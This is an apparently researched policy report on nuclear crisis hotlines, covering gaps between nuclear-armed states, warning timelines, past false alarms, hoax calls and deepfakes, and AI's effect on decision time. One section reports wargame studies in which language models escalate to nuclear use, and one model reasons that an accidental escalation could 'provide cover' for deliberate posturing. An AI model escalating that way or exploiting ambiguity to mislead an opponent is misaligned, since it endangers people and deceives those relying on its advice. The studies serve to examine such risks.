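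North Korea accounts for eight of the 26 missing pairs, Israel for another six and Pakistan for another five. The other seven are US–France, Britain–France, Britain–China, Britain–India, France–China, France–India and Russia–India. Many of these hardly need a nuclear hotline, because the two governments are allies in daily contact or have no quarrel that could lead to war.

The most worrying gap is between the United States and North Korea. The atlas lists no link between them at any level. North Korea has had several lines to South Korea, but the atlas leaves them out because South Korea has no nuclear weapons. Sending a message to Washington through Seoul would add a translation, a delay and a third government's judgement about what to pass on.

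One existing hotline serves more than two states. It connects the chief of the Russian General Staff to NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, an American general who commands the forces of many allies. Britain and France can thus learn what Moscow says without being on the call. The arrangement depends on NATO's single chain of command, and Asia has nothing comparable.

### Separate links or one shared network

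IST and the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, argue that the Cold War's "bipolar logic" cannot prevent nuclear war among nine nuclear-armed states. They want one secure system that all nine can use, and offer IST's CATALINK as a design ready for governments to evaluate.

A large group of states needs much less equipment if it shares a network than if each pair has its own link. Connecting every pair of nine states separately takes 36 links and 72 terminals, while a shared network needs nine terminals. Adding a tenth state would require nine new links with separate connections, but only one new terminal on a shared network. The saving is small for three states, which need either three separate links or one network with three terminals.

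A link between two countries is easier to negotiate than a network of nine. Two willing governments can build a link without anyone else's consent, and Washington and Moscow took about six months to get from the American working paper to a signed agreement. Nine governments would have to agree on equipment, costs, languages and rules, and any one of them could hold up the rest. Membership would also be a problem. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could not easily join a network reserved for nuclear-armed states, and other members might refuse North Korea because admitting it would look like recognition of its arsenal. The founders could avoid both problems by opening the network to any state that wants a terminal, whether or not it has nuclear weapons.

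They could also begin with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Six of the ten pairs among them are already linked, and a common network would also connect China with Britain and France. Starting with these five would avoid the question of whom to recognize as a nuclear power, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already treats them all as nuclear-weapon states. But it would leave out India and Pakistan, which fought each other in 2025, and North Korea.

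Messages are easier to keep confidential on a line between two governments than on a shared network. A leader who wants to offer a concession, or step back from a threat, has a strong reason to keep the audience small. Kosygin's ultimatum of June 1967 reached only the American side, and Johnson could answer it calmly without eight other governments reading the exchange. A shared network can encrypt a message for a single recipient, but the other members might still notice that two governments had suddenly started writing to each other, unless every terminal sent dummy traffic constantly.

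That possibility adds to an old suspicion that two powers will secretly settle matters without a third. Separate links don't remove it. In 1971 the White House sent China a written summary of its exchanges with Moscow so that Beijing would know what the two had discussed. A network that carried only messages to everyone would end the suspicion, but governments would discuss sensitive matters elsewhere. A better design allows private messages between any two members and also has a common channel where all members receive the same text at the same time.

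The common channel matters most when a crisis draws in three or more states. During the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, before either had nuclear weapons, Washington had to ask Moscow what India would do next, and Moscow had to ask Delhi, which took days.

A modern crisis could leave far less time for relays. If the United States fired a land-based missile at North Korea, the missile would fly over Russia, and both Moscow and Beijing would want an explanation within minutes. Over separate links, Washington would have to send two messages, and neither recipient could be sure that the other had received the same assurance. On a common channel, both would get the same text with the same time stamp. The time stamp would also help governments work out the order of messages. Kennedy's advisers had trouble doing this with a single adversary, and it would be much harder with three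 or four governments writing at once.

But a shared system can fail everywhere at once. One software flaw could silence all nine terminals, whereas a fault in the India–China line would not affect the Washington–Moscow line. A threat sent on the common channel would also be harder to withdraw than a private one. It makes sense to repair or build separate links between likely adversaries first, then add a network for crises that those links handle badly. Giving up existing lines to join a network would be a needless risk.

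### What the three largest powers agreed in 2026

Diplomacy in 2026 concentrated on the United States, China and Russia, although each pair of these countries already has a link. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the official Chinese list of results and includes a separate channel for AI incidents. It also records, after the eight numbered items, a commitment by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum of understanding "on crisis communication and prevention as soon as ...".

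The promise to sign the memorandum came without a date or any description of its contents. Both governments spoke of faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report. The report traces the memorandum itself to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page statement, which it calls "light on details". Whether the memorandum changes much in practice depends on whether it shortens the 48 hours' notice for a call on the DTL and whether it commits either military to answer.

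The American and Chinese militaries' Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side, opposite Senior Colonel Wang Wei. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which summarises the American statement, reports that they discussed "additional channels" for crisis management and ways to communicate quickly and effectively. No official account of the meeting comes closer to mentioning a new link.

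China's defence ministry described the meeting in more general terms. Its spokesperson, Chen Xi, said the two sides had discussed how to carry out what their presidents had agreed, strengthen communication and avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation" (Global Times, 2026). Neither account reports that anyone signed the memorandum or set a date for signing it. Carras and Wang are officials who prepare agreements and would not be on the line in a crisis. The meeting created no new way to reach either leader.

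Later that month the two militaries held their annual maritime safety talks in Shanghai. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that they reviewed how well both sides were following their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Such rules may prevent some of the collisions that would make a hotline necessary, but periodic talks can't help the two sides communicate during a sudden crisis.

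On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration. *Trump, Putin, Xi agree to nuclear risk talks* (Ulebor, 2026) reports that the White House issued it as well. In the last point of the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration also covers UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court, but it contains no hotline, notification system or shared network.

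The promised dialogue has no timetable, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). According to Reuters, Putin himself said that the statement set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. All five permanent members of the Security Council had already affirmed its sentence about nuclear war in the *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (White House, 2022), seven weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

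The format was new. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, but in Shenzhen its president endorsed a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. If it takes place, it could be the first forum in which the three governments discuss a common channel. Britain and France, which joined the 2022 statement, were absent. Renshaw and Hunnicutt found US allies already uneasy about Trump's closeness to Putin, and a three-power hotline would give them more reason to worry about deals made without them.

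### How Russia and China describe nuclear risk

Western proposals for hotlines mostly focus on accidents and misunderstandings, whereas Russia and China see the danger in US policies. In a joint statement on strategic stability in May 2025, they accused the United States of raising the risk of nuclear war. Liu, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, writes that they condemned policies including expanding alliances, missile defence and the sharing of nuclear technology. Daily Pakistan reported a joint declaration in which they accused some nuclear powers of seeking "absolute military dominance", contrary to the principles of "strategic parity and shared security".

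Russia and China returned to the subject in May 2026, days after Trump visited Beijing. In a joint statement, they warned that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, would have "serious negative consequences for international security", the SCMP reported. They also called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for a nuclear treaty, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). That treaty, New START, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February. Russia and China agreed to keep communicating with each other on nuclear arms control.

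These complaints arise because a state with a good missile shield could strike first and hope to intercept the few missiles its victim had left. Such a shield worries China more than Russia because China has fewer missiles. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China cites this imbalance as its reason for staying out of formal nuclear talks.

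On this view, reducing nuclear risk depends mainly on changing American policy, and better communication is secondary. IST and the European Leadership Network recommend that governments evaluate CATALINK partly because they could do so without changing their policies, postures or arsenals. That sounds like an easy first step in Washington, but in Beijing or Moscow it can sound like an offer to leave American policy as it is.

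Russia and China are more flexible in practice than in their statements. Russia has or has had links with five of the other eight nuclear-armed states, more than any other country, and China has links with three. These include a line between the Chinese and Russian defence ministries, which both have reportedly used. China's wording also does not rule out more links. In September it agreed with Washington on a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Chen said in November that China values strategic communication with the American military.

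Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded in a November 2026 overview that the superpower model of arms control probably won't work for three nuclear peers, and that new measures need to fit China's thinking to win its support. For a hotline, that favours equal terms over a finished American design. Equal terms would mean joint choice of equipment, equal rights to call, and no clause that makes China reveal more about its smaller arsenal than the others reveal about theirs. The 1963 agreement was similarly balanced, since each side supplied teleprinters to the other and made its own key tapes. Equal terms would not resolve the complaint about missile defence, so an American negotiator should expect Beijing to raise it.

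## Working out how much time a message has

A hotline message helps only if the recipient reads it before having to act. A designer can estimate that deadline by subtracting, from a missile's flight time, the time taken by the steps before a leader's decision and the time needed to carry the decision out. The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the United States.

### From launch to impact

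A missile launched from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the US, and one fired from a submarine near the US coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Experts quoted in The Independent's *Donald Trump would have '10 minutes to react'* estimated that a missile from North Korea would take 30 to 39 minutes to reach New York or Washington. Missiles between India and Pakistan would arrive much sooner because the two countries share a border.

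*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American response to a Russian launch minute by minute. Blair was an expert on nuclear command and a former missile launch officer.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that it is an attack |
| 4–9 | Officers reach the president and any advisers they can find |
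| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates; ground radars confirm the attack by minute 15 |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity and transmits it |
| 20–22 | Launch crews verify the order and prepare their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

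The president thus has about seven minutes to decide. Other estimates vary, partly because nobody knows how long it would take to establish that an attack was real. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*

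The same steps do not fit into a fifteen-minute flight from a submarine. If the briefing still ended at minute 10 and the president gave the order immediately, the crews would still need five minutes to launch the first American missile, which would leave just as the warheads arrived.

This deadline comes from policy as well as physics. It applies to land-based missiles that the president wants to fire before Russian warheads destroy them. American bombers could take off early in a crisis, and submarines at sea might survive an attack, so the president could wait. In Blair's timeline, the submarines do not start firing until minute 35. Critics of prompt launch say it invites a war by mistake. Its defenders reply that the president is free to delay, and that advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger"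 Alert* quotes Admiral Charles Richard, then the head of Strategic Command, as saying that hair-trigger alert is "not a thing". A government that would wait out the first explosions has far more than seven minutes to use its hotline, but the equipment has to survive those explosions.

### What one exchange takes

The State Department's record of 10 June 1967 shows how long each step of a hotline exchange took when the American president was already sitting with his advisers.

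| Step | Time in June 1967 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, discussion, drafting and approval | 11–45 minutes | None |
| From approval to sending | 4–9 minutes | Up to 5 minutes for a short message, by Drennon's 1977 estimate |
| Transmission | 1–8 minutes | Almost instant since 2008 |
| Translation and delivery to the leader | 9–13 minutes | About 10 minutes for translation alone in 1977 |

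Suppose an American president wants to ask Moscow whether a launch was deliberate. Even at the shortest of these times, the approved question would take 14 minutes to reach the Russian leader, and the answer would take another 25. The total of 39 minutes is longer than the missile's flight. Modern equipment could save up to ten minutes by making sending and transmission almost instant, but the remaining 29 minutes would still be four times as long as the president has. Even if translation and delivery were instant too, the eleven minutes that Johnson's quickest reply took would be too long.

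A denial would also prove little, because a government that had launched a surprise attack would deny it. Details that the recipient can check against its own sensors would be more useful, such as the number of missiles, where they came from and where they will land.

A one-way notice fits the available time better. If the state responsible for an accidental launch realises its mistake at once, it can send an explanation without waiting for a question. On the 1967 figures, an approved notice would take 14 minutes to reach the other leader, or about nine with modern equipment. With that equipment, a notice sent two minutes after launch could arrive about 11 minutes after launch, while the president was still deliberating. A hotline for missile emergencies should therefore make it easy to send information quickly and unprompted. Questions and answers should be exchanged earlier in the crisis,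 before anyone has launched.

### Where the minutes went in four false alarms

In November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack sent test data to NORAD's live warning displays. The data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Blair's schedule allows half that time for the first assessment. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was at home taking calls from a military assistant, who first reported 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski learned by phone that it was a false alarm one minute before he intended to call Carter, according to an account by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

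The Americans had by then launched ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed. Five days later, Brezhnev complained through the Soviet ambassador that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington's reply called parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". A short hotline message that night could have explained the launches before Moscow read about the alarm in the newspapers.

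The false alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted longer, at 33 minutes, although the warning staff recognised it sooner. The research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) reconstructed it from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming missiles and, seconds later, 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later. But new false readings followed, officers called two conferences, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific.

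Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explained why the staff had disbelieved the displays. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and different command posts saw different figures. The senators said the second conference was held to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces article finds this explanation too generous, since the officers could have ended the incident much earlier. Either way, staff spent most of the 33 minutes following procedures after NORAD had first said there was no attack.

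In the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, a satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. Physics Today notes that the more reliable ground radars could not have detected a missile until minutes later. Petrov therefore had to decide before the best evidence was available.

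On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway's Arctic coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from a submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, which was ample time, but the notice had not made it through the Russian government to the radar crews.

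People resolved all four alarms without an answer from the other capital, by comparing one sensor with another, waiting for radar data or watching where the rocket went. The cases therefore offer little evidence that a faster hotline would have resolved the alarms, but they do support using one to explain the visible reactions.

### How AI could shorten the time

AI could change how quickly each side detects, targets and decides, and how often a dispute reaches the point where minutes matter, though it does not make missiles fly faster.

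Better warning could help at first. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks. Similar tools could compare a launch's heat signature with those of past launches or recognise a faulty sensor. A system that settled the 1979 alarm in one minute instead of eight would leave people seven more minutes to decide. But leaders might not keep that extra time, because if one side can decide sooner, the other has a reason to hurry too. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control to gain what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage".

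AI could also make a false alarm harder to dismiss. In 1980 the numbers looked random, which helped the staff reject them. The Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces article discusses what would have happened if the screen had instead shown a sophisticated algorithm's assessment. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not know how the algorithm had reached its conclusion.

Faster targeting also shortens the time a message has. During the 2026 war with Iran, the US military greatly reduced targeting time by using AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets. If such a system could find mobile missile launchers or command posts within minutes, their owner might fear losing them to conventional weapons and feel pressure to use them first. Faster targeting also leaves less time to verify the intelligence behind AI assessments. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab on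 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about acting without that verification.

Automated cyber defence could start a crisis that neither government intended. If a defensive AI detects an intruder and responds by disabling a computer in another country, that country may see an attack on its network and retaliate before anyone has worked out what happened. If the computer belongs to a nuclear warning system, its loss could look like preparation for a first strike. *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* (2026), a Reuters article published by The Jerusalem Post, reports proposals in which Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai raised the general danger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wants only humans to have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Both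 were writing about what could happen, and the article reports no case in which an automated exchange has brought two nuclear powers close to war.

Advice from AI could hurry a leader even if a human makes every decision. Arms Control Today points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. It also warns that commanders may overlook options that an algorithm doesn't list. If the list leaves out asking the other side, a working hotline may go unused.

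The most extreme possibility is to automate the launch itself. The Soviet Union came close with Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to a lower-level officer if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment in which British members of parliament and the public considered a scenario where Russia invades Estonia and makes a nuclear threat to keep NATO out. Respondents found the threat more credible when a machine would carry it out, and were more willing to back down. A government might therefore think automation would help it bargain. But if nobody can stop the launch, a hotline message to that government's leader arrives too late to prevent it.

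### What happens when language models play nuclear crises

Experiments offer some evidence on the kind of advice that AI might give. They use large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games, with 329 turns in all, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The actions ran along a hidden scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war at 1,000, with the first battlefield use of nuclear weapons at 450.

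At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated in response to only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, its highest move had a median of 175, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With one, the median rose to 900 and it won six of eight. Because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, Payne could not fully separate the effect of time from that of the rest of the scenario.

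The games also included accidents. A nuclear-level move had a 5–15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than the player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a less severe move that an accident escalated. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing. This is a problem for any hotline, because a government can gain from leaving its rival unsure whether an escalation was an accident.

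*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on a larger scale. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and wording, and ran every version five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, and a nuclear threat or attack. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but the combined rate of nuclear threats and use ranged from 8% to 23% across models. That combined rate averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

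The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model this inconsistent would be a poor guide for a leader who has time to ask only once.

The language a model works in can also affect its decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a fictional conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs when its side was already winning. In a follow-up with an English prompt, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% of runs to 37%. But five models launched in most runs whatever the language.

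The rules explain part of these results. In Payne's games, the player who escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game, so restraint put a player at a disadvantage. In Touchent's, a launch guaranteed victory and the victim could not retaliate, unlike in a crisis between two nuclear powers. Computer games may also encourage escalation by hiding the human suffering war causes, a hypothesis that *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) takes from earlier research on wargaming.

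None of the three experiments tested a hotline. Payne's players could make public statements, but they could not ask a private question and wait for the answer before moving. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their options left out private signalling and requests for more information. They also have no human answers for comparison. The experiments show that deadlines, wording and language can change a model's advice on nuclear weapons, but not how often a president would follow that advice or whether a message from the adversary would change it. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

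### Reasons to expect slower change

Militaries may take years to use what AI companies can already build. Perry World House argues that how fast AI develops matters less than how fast armed forces can absorb it into training, doctrine and routine. If that is right, governments still have time to agree on rules.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. These are political statements, and Perry World House notes that governments have not yet formally committed not to let AI make launch decisions. The principle also allows AI in everything that comes before the decision. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that the United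 States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

Having a human in charge is valuable, but the 1980 alarm shows the limits of that safeguard. People could see that the sensors had detected no attack, yet they followed their checklists and sent crews to the bombers. They did the same three days later, when they knew that the system was producing false data.

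The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is strongest for nuclear launch systems, which governments change cautiously. It is weaker for conventional targeting, where AI has already been used in a war, and for cyber defence, where software can respond on its own. Missile flight times will stay the same. AI is more likely to speed up a conventional or cyber incident, leaving less time to explain it over the hotline before nuclear forces go on alert.

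### Ways to gain time

Software could save minutes by producing a draft translation of a short message in seconds. But a small error could turn a warning into a threat, or lose a decisive word such as "military" in Kosygin's ultimatum. The safest arrangement is to keep the original as the only official text, show the machine's draft beside it, labeled clearly, and have a human translator correct the draft while the leader starts reading. A machine summary would be riskier, because it could leave out the decisive word. For the most urgent notices, the two governments can avoid the problem by agreeing on texts in both languages beforehand.

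Sending the first question earlier could gain more time than typing or translating faster. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams report their confidence at minute 4, but the president's briefing does not end until minute 10. If duty officers had authority to send a standard question at minute 4, the other side would have 13 minutes to answer before the president's deadline instead of seven. The officers would need strict rules for when to send it. American command posts held more than 3,700 routine conferences on possible missile sightings in the 18 months to June 1980, and a question to Moscow each time would have caused alarm or taught the Russians to ignore the questions.

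Two governments could also let their systems exchange notices automatically, such as a report of a missile test as it happened or a notice that an alert was over. In March 1980 the Americans held a high-level conference over a Soviet submarine exercise because the projected path of one missile included Alaska and part of Oregon. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), it took five minutes to establish where the missiles had landed. With an automatic notice of the target area, the Americans could have known what to expect from the start.

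The June 1980 false alarms show a risk in this idea, because they came from a fault in an automatic message. NORAD constantly sent its command posts a filler message to check that the lines worked. The filler had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip costing less than 50 cents replaced some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD could not see what it was sending.

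Hart and Goldwater describe the repairs, which would also suit a hotline. NORAD gave the line check a format that could not report missiles, and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors before alerting the bombers. The Washington–Moscow operators already do something similar to the first repair by testing their line with poems, which nobody could mistake for a warning of war.

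Automatic notices have other risks that good formatting cannot remove. An attacker could send a false test notice to cover a real launch. Once notices become routine, a missing one may look like proof of hostile intent even if the cause is a broken server. Automation is therefore best suited to facts the recipient can check, such as a test's time and target area. Statements about intentions should come from a person with the authority to make them.

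The largest gain would come from changing the deadline. A president who did not plan to launch land-based missiles before impact would not have to decide by minute 17, and could wait for better information, including an answer from Moscow. Supporters of prompt launch argue that giving up the option would weaken deterrence. A government that keeps it cannot expect two leaders to have a considered exchange over the hotline in seven minutes.

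## How fakes can mislead a government in a crisis

Fakes can mislead a government in three ways. An attacker can forge a message on the hotline itself. An impostor can reach a leader by ordinary phone, video call or messaging app. False reports can also shape what leaders and analysts believe before anyone calls.

Advocates of new hotlines often conflate the three. At a workshop that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) held in Geneva in February 2026, participants called for cryptographic proof with every crisis message. IST's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) illustrates the need with a hoax call to the president of Poland. But that call came by ordinary telephone, so cryptography on a hotline would not have stopped it.

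### A forged message on the hotline

To forge a message on a hotline, an attacker has to get inside the system. On the original Washington–Moscow link, that would have taken a copy of the key tape or access to one of the terminals. On a computer network, it would take stolen keys, control of a terminal or a corrupt operator. Few people outside an intelligence service could do this. AI might help an attacker break in, but its ability to imitate faces and voices would not help forge a text message.

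Any reply to a forged message goes to the government that supposedly sent it, which will wonder what the reply is about. The forgery could therefore be discovered within one exchange, unless the attacker also controls the traffic in the other direction. In a missile emergency that may be too late, because a forged note explaining a launch as an accident would only have to fool its reader for a quarter of an hour.

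There is no public record of a forged message on a nuclear hotline. That is weak evidence of safety, because governments keep hotline use secret and would have good reason to hide a forgery. The closest parallels are NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when genuine displays accidentally showed false warnings.

### An impostor on an ordinary call

The most dangerous known hoax call involved two nuclear-armed states. On 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. Pakistan put its air force on "highest alert" for the next 24 hours, according to a Reuters report carried by RFE/RL. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, which draws on a leaked American cable, adds that Pakistani officials spoke of scrambling fighter jets and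 that Pakistan urged Western governments to restrain India.

The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had made the call, but he had not made it. In The Financial Express' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008), Mukherjee said he had last spoken to Zardari in May. The impostor had also tried to reach Rice, but her officials' checks stopped the call. Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, could not establish at the time whether the caller was a prankster, someone in the Indian ministry or someone in Pakistan.

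Pakistan changed the readiness of its forces after a fake call that involved no AI. It had other reasons to be nervous that weekend, so the call may not have been the only cause.

To reach a senior politician by phone, an impostor needs a number, a plausible story and an official willing to put the call through. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) lists twenty successful hoax calls to prominent politicians between 2003 and March 2022. It attributes fourteen, one tentatively, to Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, a Russian comedy duo known as Vovan and Lexus. Many people suspect them of working with Russian intelligence, which they deny. To reach the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, someone posing as a Ukrainian embassy aide emailed a government department, which forwarded the request to his ministry. Walker concludes that the lapses so far have mostly been procedural.

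In July 2020, two Russian pranksters hoaxed President Andrzej Duda of Poland, who had just won re-election. He talked for eleven minutes with a man he believed to be António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. CTV News' *Polish president pranked by Russians pretending to be UN chief* reports that an official at Poland's UN mission had authorised the call. Two government employees lost their jobs, according to Polskie Radio's *Two fired over hoax phone call to Polish president* (2020).

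Duda said afterwards that the caller's voice was "very similar" to Guterres's. The Moscow Times' *Russian Pranksters Trick Newly Re-Elected Polish President* (2020) reports that he said he grew suspicious when the caller pronounced the Polish vodka name Żubrówka better than the real Guterres does. IST's workshop report calls this a deepfake, but the press accounts describe a prankster on the telephone and give no sign that AI was used. There is also no sign that the call changed a decision.

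The pair reached Duda again at a far more dangerous moment, the night of 15 November 2022. A missile had exploded that day in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and for some hours nobody could rule out a Russian attack on a NATO member. Duda spent seven minutes talking to a caller posing as Emmanuel Macron, the French president. RTÉ reported that the caller had a thick Russian accent, which suggests another human mimic.

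Notes from Poland's *Polish president duped by prankster pretending to be Macron* (2022) summarises the recording, in which Duda told the caller that President Biden did not blame Russia for the explosion but Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, did. He said he was considering only Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which provides for consultations, not Article 5, which commits members to respond to an attack. Duda hung up after the caller said he was tired of both Biden and Zelensky.

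The hoax seems to have changed no decision, and most of what Duda said matched the allies' public statements. But it let a stranger learn, that same night, how a NATO president saw the incident and what he planned to do. The information was reassuring, because Duda kept repeating that he didn't want a war with Russia. The same method could have led a less careful leader to make a rash threat.

Fake video calls can be made without deepfakes. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each held a video call with someone who looked like Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Berlin's city government first suspected a deepfake, but reporters for the German broadcaster ARD traced the pictures to an earlier interview with Klitschko, which suggested that the hoaxers had re-edited real footage. The hoax duo Vovan and Lexus claimed responsibility. The calls embarrassed the mayors but had no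 known effect on policy.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April someone had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials. In June an impostor used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal, according to a State Department cable disclosed in July. American officials described the attempts as unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. With AI, the impostor didn't need to be a talented mimic, and could use Signal to contact officials without going through a switchboard.

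### False reports before anyone calls

An attacker can spread false reports without access to a government by publishing them where journalists, politicians and analysts will find them and pass them on. QOSHE's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), a copy of a Foreign Affairs essay, gives two wartime examples. In March 2022 a deepfake showed Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and in 2023 another showed President Putin declaring a full mobilisation. Neither the surrender nor the mobilisation happened.

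During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, most of the false reports were simple. People shared old footage and video game clips as scenes from the battle, and Indian television channels reported an attack on the port of Karachi that never happened. At least one fake used AI to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets carried it. No public evidence shows that the false reports changed a military order, but they added to the public anger that both governments had to resist when their officers arranged the ceasefire.

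Russia's "dirty bomb" campaign of October 2022 is harder to classify, because the false report came from a minister in genuine phone calls. A dirty bomb spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. On 23 October the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, told several Western counterparts by phone that Ukraine was preparing to set one off and blame Russia. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 23* (Clark, 2022) judged that the likely aim was to intimidate NATO and press Ukraine into concessions. The next day a Russian general said that two Ukrainian organisations were in the "final stage" of building a dirty bomb (The Moscow Times, *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'*, 2022).

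Western governments were alarmed more by what the claim might reveal about Russia than by what it alleged about Ukraine. *Six Days in October*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats it as nuclear signalling that followed two months of Russian setbacks. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises a further argument by the researcher Polina Sinovets that Putin wanted to justify in advance the possible use of a tactical nuclear weapon, and so protect 20,000 to 30,000 troops while they withdrew across the Dnipro River.

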